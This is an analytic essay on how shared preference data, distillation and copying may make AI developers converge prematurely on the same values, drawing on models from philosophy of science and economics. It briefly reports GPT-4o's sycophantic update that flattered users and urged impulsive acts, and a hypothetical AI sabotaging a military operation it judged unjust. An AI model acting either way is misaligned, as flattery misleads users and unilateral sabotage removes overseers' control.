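Results are the hardest part of these models to match to AI development. A drug either works or doesn't, while an AI developer sees ratings, test scores, usage figures and complaints. If a user gives a thumbs-up to advice to leave a secure job, the developer learns that they liked the advice, but not whether they were glad of it a year later.

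AI developers also differ from Zollman's doctors in that they mostly share inputs, such as datasets, judge models and text, rather than findings. When ten doctors share their findings, some of the errors cancel out because each doctor contributes a separate batch of evidence. Ten developers who download the same dataset have only one batch between them, so its errors reach all of them.

Closed developers read open research but publish little themselves. Philosophers have modelled industry scientists who do the same, and the secretive group tends to find the truth more often than the other scientists. The others have less evidence, so they keep trying different options for longer, and the secretive group learns from their results. Secrecy can therefore preserve some diversity, though it mainly benefits the secretive group.

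### Which model fits which practice

No single model covers everything developers do.

| Practice | Closest model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a preference dataset | Doctors who all react to the same batch of results | Reuse adds no new results |
| Merging older datasets | People who average one another's opinions | Developers can check where the data came from |
| Copying a rival's method | An information cascade | Developers can test the method later and drop it |
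| Training on a leading model's answers | Copying the best solution found so far | The leader may be best at coding, not at values |
| Pretraining on much the same text | None; it resembles a shared starting opinion | The two-drug model needs varied starting opinions |

Zollman also reviews models of opinion pooling, in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions and receive no new evidence. These people count the same opinion several times without noticing, and those with the most connections have too much influence. Two laboratory experiments confirmed that group estimates lean towards the first guesses of the best-connected members. In open preference data, GPT-4 has been the best-connected source. A developer that merges UltraFeedback with the Skywork set counts some of GPT-4's preferences twice, though it may think it is combining two separate sources.

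Copying a method is more like a cascade. A developer can see which method a rival used in a successful product, but rarely sees the experiments that failed. If four companies have adopted a method, a fifth may reasonably follow them even if its own small tests favoured another, and its choice then looks like further support for the method. These cascades should break more easily than those in the marble game, where each person guesses only once, because a developer gets new results after every release.

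*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026), which simulates scientists who use AI tools, is the closest work to distillation. In the main version, 100 research teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on nine others. An AI tool can advise on ten of the decisions, and it gives every team the most successful team's current choices on those ten, whatever the receiving team has decided on the other ten.

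The tool reduced the variety of approaches by about 25% on average. It improved the final results when teams used it in moderation and the ten decisions were largely independent of the others. When the two halves of the problem were closely linked, it had little effect on the results or made them worse. Teams that could explore 15 of the 20 decisions by themselves often progressed faster at first but ended up with worse results than teams without the tool.

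A developer that trains on a leading model's answers also copies part of another developer's solution into a different system. If the comparison holds, strong developers stand to lose the most by doing this, because they could have explored more on their own.

None of these models covers values acquired as a side effect of copying something else. A company that copies Claude's coding answers chooses them for the code, but its AI models may also pick up some of Claude's priorities. The company would not have compared those priorities with others or judged them to be better, even mistakenly.

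*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, a 2025 paper that cites Zollman, examines diversity among language models. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tests temporary dissent in groups of AI agents. Dissent helped groups built on one OpenAI model, but it helped groups built on a Google model only when the agents revised their views as well as varying their answers. Neither paper is about companies choosing values, so the comparison between AI developers and the modelled communities is an analogy that still needs testing.

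### Five developers and one set of ratings

Suppose five developers are deciding how their models should give advice. With the *wishes approach*, a model helps users do what they say they want. With the *long-term approach*, it also considers what will be good for them later, and sometimes pushes back. If a user wants to leave a secure job, a model taking the wishes approach might write a resignation letter, while one taking the long-term approach might ask about savings. MacAskill and Davidson discuss a similar choice between "obedient" and "ethical" AI.

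Suppose also that the long-term approach is slightly better and that raters prefer its answers 51% of the time. The developers know only that the figure is either 51% or 49%. They start out 40%, 45%, 55%, 60% and 65% confident that the long-term approach is better, so three of them want to use it.

All five then train on the same 1,000 ratings. By bad luck, the long-term answer wins only 490 of them. There are 20 more losses than wins, so Bayes' rule multiplies each developer's odds by (0.49 / 0.51)²⁰, or about 0.45. The most confident developer falls from 65% to about 45% and the rest end up lower, so all five choose the wishes approach.

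The next ratings compare answers written by the developers' new models, which all follow users' stated wishes. No pair includes a long-term answer, so the developers would learn nothing about the approach they dropped by collecting more ratings.

In this example, all five developers drop the long-term approach if it wins 492 or fewer of the 1,000 shared ratings. The table compares the chance of this with the chance under two other arrangements, in which the three interested developers each collect their own 1,000 ratings.

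| Source of the ratings | Chance that all five drop the long-term approach after one round |
|---|---|
| One shared set of 1,000 | 13% |
| Three sets of 1,000, all pooled | 9% |
| Three sets of 1,000, each kept private | 0.5% |

Keeping data private is by far the safest option in the first round. But if it stayed private, the two sceptical developers would never see any evidence for the long-term approach, so the others would eventually have to share their results.

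So far, the ratings have been noisy but unbiased. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that short-term ratings are also biased when people ask for personal advice, because what users want to hear often differs from what will help them. Suppose the answers that leave users better off in the long term win only 45% of immediate comparisons. They would still win a majority of 100 ratings by chance about 13% of the time, but a majority of 1,000 ratings less than 0.1% of the time.

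More data then makes the mistake more certain. Collecting it separately wouldn't help either, because each developer would probably reach the same wrong conclusion alone. The developers would still agree prematurely, but not because they shared data.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case of misleading ratings. An update to GPT-4o included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Automatic tests had generally gone well, and users who tried the model early seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

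In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is roughly the correction that the five developers failed to make. OpenAI could make it because its approach produced visible failures. Unlike the doctors in the two-drug model, real developers may go back to a neglected option when the popular one turns out worse than they thought.

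Ratings may also be only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy across the training stages of several open models. On most of its measures, supervised fine-tuning added more sycophancy than preference training did, though preference training still added 7.2 percentage points on one test of Ai2's Tülu 3. The five developers could therefore end up with the wishes approach by sharing fine-tuning answers, even if each collected its own ratings.

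### Whether the conditions for the Zollman effect hold

The advantage of sparse communication appears only in small communities with noisy results and options that are nearly equal. The leading developers are few enough to form a small community, but the One-Word Census covered models from more than 20 developers, and universities test training methods too. Some of these groups may not count as independent, since a developer that copies its rivals adds little new evidence.

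Whether results are noisy depends on what developers measure. If raters prefer the better option 50.1% of the time, a batch of 1,000 ratings will favor the worse option almost half the time, but a batch of a million will do so only about 2% of the time. A company with a popular chatbot can collect that many ratings, so bias is a better explanation than bad luck for any mistake it makes with short-term ratings.

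Long-term outcomes are much noisier. Anderson and colleagues point out that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it. Finding out requires follow-up, which yields sparse evidence that is hard to turn into a training signal. A few hundred unlucky results of this kind could plausibly mislead a whole field, especially if every company relied on the same study.

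Nobody knows how large the differences between value rankings are. If one ranking were much better than another by a measure developers tracked, they would probably notice soon. Two sensible rankings might also do equally well on average while each serves different people badly.

Unlike the doctors, AI developers can also get evidence about an option without adopting it, by training an experimental model and testing it on volunteers before deciding whether to release it. Immediate reactions are easy to test this way, but testing long-term effects would require the volunteers to rely on the model for months.

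The fourth premise is weak for close decisions between values, because developers' models still disagree about many of them. It is more plausible for how developers judge advice, since immediate approval became a standard measure before anyone had tried long-term outcomes on a similar scale. However, the bias in that measure is a better explanation than the Zollman effect.

### Three meanings of a right answer

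A community can settle on the wrong option only if some option is right. In the two-drug model, the better drug is the one that cures more patients. The better ranking of values could be the one people want, the one that keeps AI systems safe, or the one that is morally right.

Developers can ask people what values they want AI to have, but the answers may not form a single ranking. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 leading models with 1,649 people in the United States. Participants chose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Every value had supporters, and the largest group made up less than a third of the sample.

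If every developer adopted the most popular ranking of values, most people would get a model that put some other value above their favourite. Having more models wouldn't necessarily help. Mitic and colleagues calculate that a choice between two models, one devoted to honesty and the other to autonomy, would leave people with 47% less regret on average than the 23 existing models. On this reading, agreeing on any single option is a mistake, and the two-drug model can't represent that.

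People's wishes can also change, partly because of the AI models they use, whereas the drugs' success rates in the two-drug model stay fixed however many doctors prescribe them.

The question of what keeps systems safe is closest to the two-drug model, because one way of training a model may really be less likely to lead to disaster. But the important results are rare. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, a general planning a coup tells an AI system to make a new regiment loyal only to him. An obedient system might comply, while one with stronger ethical commitments might refuse. In another, an ethical system decides that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it, so the government replaces the system with a rival's purely obedient model.

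Each approach fails in a different kind of emergency, and ordinary use produces little evidence about either. Market pressure won't reveal which is better, since customers seldom choose an assistant for how it would act in a constitutional crisis. Developers also can't run repeated real-world trials to measure how often coups occur under each approach. They have to rely on simulations and argument, which leaves more room for shared mistakes.

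An answer could be popular and safe but still morally wrong. Most people in a society might want an assistant that helps them mistreat an unpopular minority, and that assistant might never threaten human control. Philosophers have long debated whether there is a fact about what the assistant should do, beyond what people want and what is safe.

### Whether morality has a right answer

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Their best evidence is the experience of moral error. People who came to oppose slavery did not just acquire a new taste, and slavery would still have been wrong if everyone had kept approving of it. A critic may reply that moral facts would be very strange, because nobody can observe or measure them. Realists can answer that we also think people ought to believe what the evidence supports, and nobody can observe that "ought"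 either. If being strange doesn't refute that "ought", it is a weak objection to moral facts.

If moral realists are right, ten developers could all agree and still be wrong, as the worry about monoculture requires. But user ratings would be poor evidence that they were wrong. Realists usually look for moral truth by testing principles against particular cases and checking for inconsistencies, so the results developers ought to share would include arguments.

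Constructivists think that moral truths exist but depend on a suitable procedure, such as agreement among free and informed people under fair conditions. This explains how we can know moral truths without detecting mysterious facts, and why those truths should matter to us. It also allows that a whole society can be wrong. A slave-owning society's approval of slavery counts for little because it leaves out the slaves, who could reasonably reject the arrangement.

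On this view, how developers came to agree is especially important. If models rank autonomy first because a few hundred annotators once did, the agreement was reached without the procedure that could have justified it. Constructivists hold that hearing from people with different interests is part of what makes an answer right, whereas in the two-drug model diversity is only a way of finding the better drug.

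Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or community. Their strongest evidence is disagreement that persists after careful thought. Two well-informed people may understand every consequence of leaving a secure job and still disagree about how much a grown child owes their parents. Relativists see no neutral position from which to rank the two standards. They needn't conclude that every moral judgment is equally good, because people can misapply their own standards, hold inconsistent ones or get the facts wrong.

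For a relativist, no ranking could be best for everyone, and a model that gave all communities the same ranking would misrepresent many of them. But suppose decades of using the same assistants led every community to adopt the same standards. A relativist could call this a loss by the old standards, but not by the new ones. Realists and many constructivists could still say that the whole world had made a mistake.

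Agreement between models would be useful evidence in this debate if the models had reached it independently. *The Specification Trap* (2025) asks whether independently developed AI value systems would converge on similar principles or reflect the circumstances of their development. Convergence would fit moral realism but wouldn't prove it. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that AI systems could share values through convergent evolution even if moral realism is false, because some values may help any agent to flourish. Today's models can't cleanly test either idea because their developers have shared so much.

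### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes a case for variety that doesn't depend on settling this debate. Mill argued that because people are fallible, they should be free to try different ways of life, which he called "experiments of living", and see in practice what each is worth. A custom may rest on narrow experience, or people may have drawn the wrong lesson from that experience. A custom that is good for most people may be bad for a particular person. And people who follow a custom only because it is the custom get no practice in making choices.

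These points apply directly to a shared ranking of values. The annotators who produced it may have had narrow experience, or their short-term ratings may have been misleading. The ranking may suit a single person with savings but not someone who supports a family. If every assistant gives the same advice about leaving a secure job, users also have less reason to think the decision through.

The experimenters Mill had in mind were adults who choose how to live and accept the risks themselves. A developer that changes its model's values is instead experimenting on other people, who may not know about the change. Mill's argument therefore gives more support to letting users choose between openly different assistants than to letting companies try out values on them. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* similarly proposes that each leading developer build many kinds of AI, based on many constitutions.

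An experiment in living also takes time. Someone may need years to find out whether they were right to put their family before their career, and another person might judge the same life differently. Developers often replace a model within months, so to learn the results they would have to keep following its users long after withdrawing it.

### Whether developers could change course

The fifth premise is that developers would find it hard to undo their agreement. The extreme form of this is value lock-in. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) quotes a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which powerful actors might adopt many different values before lock-in, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. There is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker forms of persistence, but the disagreements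 between today's developers show that lock-in has not happened yet.

Regular retraining is the best reason for optimism. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training after pretraining. When it withdrew the sycophantic update, it first changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. Experiments with small models suggest that developers can change many of a model's values by fine-tuning it on new data, though some leanings from pretraining last longer.

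But OpenAI had an earlier version to restore and a problem that was easy to see. A mild preference for autonomy in every company's models might attract no complaints. Retraining wouldn't remove it if developers used the same ratings, judge models and example answers as before.

Users could also make a mistake harder to correct. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which AI models learn beliefs from people, repeat them, and then learn from the people they have influenced. In the paper's mathematical model, many users and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. The users make their own measurements and consult the AI system, which learns from all of them. The users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it.

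Everyone therefore counts the same evidence more than once. Whether they recover depends on this number:

number of users × the system's trust in each user × each user's trust in the system

Full trust counts as 1. If the result is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth, but if it is more than 1, nobody does. With 100 users and trust of 0.05 in each direction, the result is 0.25, so the group recovers. With trust of 0.2 in each direction, the result is 4, and the group becomes certain of something false. In that case, new measurements add the same amount of evidence each round while the recycled confidence keeps multiplying, so early errors eventually outweigh everything people learn later.

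This trap is worse than the one in the two-drug model, because people keep collecting good evidence and still don't recover. But the result depends on nobody realising that the system is repeating their own beliefs. Fact-checking would weaken the loop, as would anything the system learned from sources other than human opinion. People might also trust the system less as the number of users grew, which would limit the effect.

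Qiu, He and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, using about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study.

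The evidence from following individual heavy users was weaker. Six measures all pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. The researchers call their findings preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of ideas in people's messages also doesn't show that their values changed, since they may just have found a new version useful for particular tasks.

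How often an assistant updates also matters. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model people with personal AI assistants in a world where the most suitable values gradually change. In each round, an assistant closes a fraction λ (lambda) of the gap between its picture of the user's values and the user's actual values. The assistant pulls the user back towards its old picture with strength α (alpha), while experience pulls the user towards the most suitable values with strength w.

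If the most suitable values change at a steady speed v, and we leave out other influences, the equations give the distance by which the user lags behind:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Without an assistant, the lag would be v / w. If α is 0.2, an assistant that closes 5% of the gap in each round makes the lag five times as long (1 + 0.2 / 0.05), while one that closes 50% makes it only 1.4 times as long. Frequent updating therefore removes most of the added lag, which supports the optimistic view of retraining.

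The update has to contain new information, though. In this model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if both have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". A developer that retrains every month on its users' approval could be in the same position, because its model can keep up with its users without keeping up with what would be good for them.

Habits outside the model may be the hardest to reverse. MacAskill and Davidson think several stable outcomes are possible. People who get used to assistants with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with anything legal, while people who get used to assistants that act as tools may resent one that objects. Companies would then build what their customers expected. Existing training data, staff who prefer familiar methods, and older models that help develop newer ones could also make it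 hard for them to change.

Forethought's essay suggests that some moral progress may have depended on new generations growing up without fully absorbing their elders' views. A newly trained AI model could offer a similar fresh start, but only if its developer doesn't use the previous model's answers and judgements to teach it the same values.

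## What diversity costs and how it could be kept

Some researchers and company leaders want AI developers to agree more, and soon. They have several reasons, and the worry about shared errors counts against some of those reasons much more than others.

### The case for early agreement

If all leading models shared a minimum standard of safe behaviour, none would help someone build a biological weapon or stage a coup. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* adds that agreement could prevent conflict. In its example, country A is six months ahead of country B in AI. B's leaders cannot tell whether A's systems would obey an order to depose them, so they threaten A's data centres. If both countries' systems followed a constitution they had negotiated and could verify, B would know what A's AI would refuse to do.

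In what Forethought calls "compromise alignment", developers would look for behaviour that a broad coalition of powerful groups could accept. They would get those groups to commit to it in advance, because nobody can negotiate calmly once a crisis has begun.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published calls for regulation within five weeks, with remarkably similar proposals. Three companies that face the same pressures could easily overlook the same danger, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. But a short public list of rules is easier to criticise than a bias hidden in a preference dataset.

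Agreement could also protect people from the least careful developer. Suppose each of ten developers has a 5% chance of releasing a model that will help build a biological weapon. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one such model appears is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten rely on one safeguard that either works or fails for everyone, the chance is 5%. Sharing errors is an advantage here because a single bad model is enough for a disaster.

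Advice about leaving a secure job is different, because a user who doubts one assistant can ask another. The worst case is that all ten assistants are wrong, which almost never happens if their errors are independent but happens 5% of the time if the errors share a source. Sharing therefore makes second opinions less useful, even though it protects people from weapons. It has a drawback for weapons too, since a trick that defeats the shared safeguard works on every model.

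Small developers benefit from shared data because it is cheap. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that 100,000 human preference judgements cost at least $130,000 in annotators' labour, while the same number of pairs written and judged by AI models costs at most about $2,000. Some university groups could not train assistants without cheap or free data, so sharing may increase the number of developers even as it makes their models more alike. Several free datasets from different annotators would keep most of this benefit with less risk of shared errors.

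Sharing data can also make outside scrutiny easier. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) calls for standardised government guidelines and for open alignment datasets, which are expensive to build but allow many later analyses. Argilla could find the fault in UltraFeedback because the data was public, though Hugging Face had already trained a model on it. This benefit comes from openness, however, and developers could keep it while using different data if each published its own dataset for outsiders to compare.

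Finally, each political camp could end up with an assistant that flatters it. Forethought warns of a backlash if people see a model as serving one company, ideology or country, and a government might nationalise its developer. A shared norm of even-handedness would reduce this risk, but someone would still have to decide which views deserve a hearing, and every model could get that wrong in the same way. Still, a model built to please one camp adds little useful diversity, because its developer isn't trying to find out whether the camp is right.

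### Agreement on a minimum

Most of these benefits require agreement on only a few things, such as prohibitions, safety tests and what developers must disclose, and none requires every model to weigh freedom against security in the same way. Forethought itself thinks the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters.

A rule belongs in the minimum if one developer's mistake could harm everyone and if only a catastrophe would provide the evidence that the rule is needed. A rule against helping with biological weapons meets both conditions. A rule about how much to encourage someone who is leaving a job meets neither, because developers can try different answers and correct them.

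Existing specifications do not separate the two neatly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm among the company's goals, which most developers would accept. It also says models should follow a chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result. That rule is much more contestable, and Anthropic gives Claude more room to object. If every developer adopted the whole document in order to prevent serious harm, they would all adopt the chain of command too.

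### Exploration as a public good

Outside the minimum, developers acting alone may explore too little, because exploration is a public good. Suppose an experiment with long-term feedback costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of finding an improvement worth $20 million to each of five developers. Each developer's expected benefit is $4 million, so none will run the experiment alone, even though their combined expected benefit is $20 million.

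Economists have studied this with a version of the two-armed bandit in which players can learn from one another's trials. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) showed that players are tempted to let others do the experimenting, but that a player may also experiment more now if that will bring forward useful experiments by others. In a related model, *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) found too little experimentation in every equilibrium where players' choices depend only on their current beliefs. In theory, players can overcome this with strategies that also respond to what others did earlier. For developers, that might mean an agreement in which each keeps experimenting as long as the others do.

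Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) report that people in the laboratory also behaved as if they were leaving exploration to others, though some became "lonely pioneers" who experimented alone. *The Independence Thesis*, by Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, makes the general point that rational individuals can form an irrational group. Each of the five developers above makes a sensible decision, but together they leave a worthwhile experiment undone.

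Competition, by contrast, encourages variety. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models producers who use AI tools to make content and earn less when others make the same thing. The word game Scattergories has the same incentive, since players score only for valid answers that nobody else gives. Stronger competition led to more variety, and an AI model that performed worse on its own could still keep some of the market by giving unusual answers. Raghavan concludes that homogenisation is unlikely to last in competitive markets, but also proves that competition produces less variety than would be best for everyone.

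This effect is probably weaker for values than for slogans. A company loses customers if its slogan sounds like everyone else's, but someone who asks a model about leaving a job isn't directly harmed when a stranger gets the same advice. Customers therefore have less reason to reward a developer for having different values, unless they want a model that agrees with them.

### Ways to preserve diversity for a while

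In 2023, the philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor examined the mechanisms that maintain disagreement in models of science and asked which ones a real community could use without doing more harm than good. For each mechanism, the table gives their conclusion, the nearest equivalent among AI developers, and the people who would bear the burden.

| Mechanism | Wu and O'Connor's verdict | Equivalent among AI developers | Who bears the cost |
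|---|---|---|---|
| Limited communication | Usually does more harm than good | Keep preference data and results private | Everyone, through slower learning |
| Stubbornness and confirmation bias | Too risky to encourage, but removing them may also do harm | Keep a house approach despite poor ratings | The developer and its users |
| Ignoring marginalised researchers | Unjust; promote their work instead | Use data and methods from outside the leading companies | Developers, who must look for them |
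| Company secrecy | Require companies to share research, perhaps after a delay | Publish old preference data and failed experiments | The company that paid for the research |
| A more varied community | Promising and fairly cheap | Recruit staff and annotators from more backgrounds | Mostly developers |
| Central funding | Promising | Pay teams to test neglected approaches | Taxpayers or a group of developers |

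They reject limited communication as a general policy partly because nobody knows in advance which problems are hard enough for it to help. Limiting communication can also make temporary disagreements permanent. But a short period of isolation can still be a useful check. Four teams working on the Event Horizon Telescope produced images of a black hole separately before comparing them, so their agreement was real evidence. Developers could similarly have separate groups collect preferences under the same instructions, and compare the resulting reward models before using any of them.

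Central funding comes closest to the ideal strategy for a bandit problem, which is to use the best option most of the time and occasionally test the others. A funder could give most of its money to promising approaches and reserve some for the rest, or use a lottery where experts disagree. Wu and O'Connor suggest compensating researchers who take less promising projects, because those researchers are less likely to discover anything. The main obstacle is that businesses fund about 72% of American research and development, so public funders cannot direct most of it. In AI, a fund paid for by the leading developers might have more influence than a government grant programme.

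It would also be unethical for a developer to give users advice it believes is worse just to preserve an approach. The same standard applies in medicine, where doctors should enrol patients in a trial only when they are uncertain which treatment is better. It is better to fund developers who already believe in different approaches.

Prolonged disagreement can also help people who want to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. An AI company could similarly cite disagreement among experts to delay a safety rule. This is another reason to settle the minimum early and leave other questions open for longer.

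### Copying a better solution instead of the best

Most of these mechanisms require someone to hide results or use an option that looks worse. *Better than Best* (Wu, 2023) simulates a simpler change to how people copy one another. Each solution is a string of 20 zeros and ones, so there are just over a million possible solutions. How much each digit adds to a solution's value depends on several other digits, which makes the landscape rugged, with many local peaks.

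Wu compared two communities of 100 agents, with the same starting solutions and the same random network. They followed different rules when it was time to copy:

- **Best:** each agent copies the highest-scoring neighbour.
- **Better:** each agent copies a neighbour chosen at random from those who score higher than the agent does.

An agent with no better neighbour changes one of its own digits at random and keeps the change if its score rises. In rounds without copying, all agents do this. Agents copy as often as every round or as rarely as every fifth round, and Wu ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

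The "best" community improved faster at first and agreed sooner, but the "better" community finished with a higher average score in more than 74% of the combinations, including all those where agents did not copy in every round. In denser networks, the final scores of the "best" community fell significantly, while the "better" community stayed accurate. Its agents copied several good solutions, which gave them time to search around each one before they agreed.

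Copying in every round can remove this advantage. Suppose solution C is slightly better than B, and a small improvement to B leads to a decent peak while a small improvement to C leads to a higher one. The "best" community goes straight to C, while the "better" community splits between B and C. If the agents at B reach their peak first, those at C may copy them and abandon C just before reaching the higher peak.

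For AI developers, the closest equivalent to the "best" rule is for everyone to distil from the leading model. With six developers ranked by the quality of their models, the lower five would all learn from the top one. If each of the five instead picked a teacher at random from the developers ahead of it, only about 2.3 of them would pick the leader on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5). Wu's results also suggest that developers should do a good deal of their own training between rounds of copying.

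The comparison is loose because Wu's agents copy whole solutions and have one score for everything that matters. A developer that picks a teacher model for its coding ability may acquire the teacher's values by accident, and spreading the choice over several teachers would help only if their values differed. Restrictions on the use of closed models' output would also limit which teachers developers could choose.

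Developers have little reason to adopt the "better" rule alone. Wu also tested a mixed community in which 40% of agents followed it and the rest copied the best. This community did better than one where everyone copied the best, but worse than one where everyone followed the "better" rule. The agents who copied the best had higher scores early on and then benefited from discoveries the others made possible. A company that chose a weaker teacher would similarly risk falling behind for a release, and its rivals would share any later benefit.

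### Separate feedback, base models and disclosure

If developers collected feedback from separate populations, one group's leanings would no longer reach every model. The cost would be small for a large company. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per human-annotated pair, but it used fewer than 20 trained annotators, too few to represent a population, and the work took about nine months. Recruiting hundreds of people in several countries would cost more and take longer. The candidate answers would also have to express different values, and negatively correlated sampling can help with that.

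The developer bears these costs immediately, while the benefits may take several generations of models to appear. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* illustrates this on a small scale. Hodel and West divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. In each of ten rounds, the models wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the models as training data for the next round.

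The single model predicted real Wikipedia text best at first, because it had the most data, so a company judged on its next release would have chosen it. But its performance fell quickly as it learned from its own output, and over all ten rounds the group of four did best on average. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Replacing 10% of the model-written text with original text in each round also helped, but less than having more models did. The models in the main experiment had only about 125 million parameters, and predicting Wikipedia text does not test values.

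If developers shared preference data but used different base models, some differences between their models would remain, as they did between Llama and Gemma in Christian and colleagues' experiments. Pretraining a leading model from scratch is extremely expensive, so small developers have to choose among open base models. They will tend to choose whichever performs best, because none of them has much reason to accept a weaker base for the sake of variety across the field. A public funder could pay for open base models trained on deliberately different text.

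Disclosure is cheaper, and it would let outsiders see which models agree independently of one another. Developers could state who wrote the candidate answers, which people or models judged them, and roughly how much of the training data came from each source. Publishing a specification does not provide this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) noted that Anthropic combines human feedback, Constitutional AI and character training, so it is unclear how much each shapes Claude.

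A company that discloses its data sources may reveal trade secrets or admit to using a competitor's output without permission. The disclosure mostly benefits others, such as researchers and smaller developers who want to avoid counting the same source twice. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of going first, though some companies would still have more to hide than others.

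### Monoculture Robust Learning

*Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether several developers can share the only available dataset without their models all misclassifying the same people. Cohen and colleagues measure the chance that every developer's model misclassifies a particular person. They distinguish errors caused by an unlucky sample of data from errors caused by random choices during training, such as the order of examples.

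One method is to split the data. If training on a separate part gives each model a chance q of failing the person, the chance that all k models fail is

qᵏ

With three models and q at 5%, this is 0.0125%. Each part must be large enough to train an accurate model, so three developers need about three times as much data in total.

The other method is to give every developer the whole dataset and use different random choices each time. This works if the training method is stable, meaning that with the same random choices it usually reaches the same verdict on a person even when the data changes. Let ρ (rho) be the chance that two different samples lead to different verdicts. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if q is below 50%, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets

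chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With three models, q at 5% and ρ at 1%, the chance is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of datasets. The remaining datasets have no such guarantee. Stability helps to produce variety because, if changing the data rarely changes the verdict, most errors must come from the random choices, and making those choices again for each model gives it a fresh chance to be right.

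The amount of data that stability requires grows roughly with 1/ρ², a factor of 10,000 in this example, compared with three for splitting. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the data unless developers need stability for another reason.

Neither method can replace missing information. If a group makes up 1% of the population, one shared sample needs 459 people to bring the chance of missing the group below 1%, and 688 to bring it below 0.1%. Training more models on the same sample does not change these numbers.

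A shared base model can also undo some of the benefit. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of failing a certain person if it builds on one half of the available base models, and no chance if it builds on the other half. Three developers that choose their bases independently all fail the person 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If they share one randomly chosen base, they all fail the person 0.4% of the time (half of 0.2³), even though each developer's own error rate is 10% in both cases.

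These results apply to yes-or-no decisions with a correct answer, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Cohen and colleagues leave rankings and generated text to future work, so the formulas cannot predict how much splitting preference data would reduce shared errors about values. The formulas do show why a developer might not want to split the data. It would give up data that could make its own model more accurate, while the main beneficiaries would be people whom every other developer would also have failed.

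### One model with many views

Pluralistic alignment tries to make a single model serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes three forms:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the range of reasonable answers. It would give a user both the case for leaving a secure job and the case for staying. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
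- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a perspective that the user or developer chooses, such as one that puts family duty first.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model's answers match the spread of views in a population. If 60% of people would recommend staying, so would about 60% of its answers.

Each form could fix the problem of one rigid ranking for everyone. Prompting for varied answers already helps a little, and a model that reliably gave varied answers might serve users better than ten models from different developers that each gave only one view.

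But the views in one model still depend on one developer's data and judgement. An Overton model may leave out a reasonable option because its training data did. A steerable model may offer a caricature of traditional values if the judge used to train it misunderstood them, and a distributional model will copy any bias in the survey it is trained to match. For example, a model might give excellent arguments both for leaving a job and for staying, but wrongly assume in both that the user can easily return later. Hearing both sides would not protect the user from that mistake. A second developer's model might catch it, provided it did not learn from the same source.

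In Raghavan's Scattergories experiments, switching to a different model changed the answers much more than rewording the request did, which supports using more than one model. The One-Word Census shows that switching also has limits, since models from many developers choose oak as a tree and carrot as a vegetable. How independently the developers worked therefore matters more than how many there are.

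Developers will probably make their own models pluralistic more readily than they will keep them independent of other companies' models. Collecting varied preferences and testing many perspectives costs money, but users notice when an assistant understands their values, and they may pay for it. Independence also costs money, and its main benefit appears only when another company's model is wrong.
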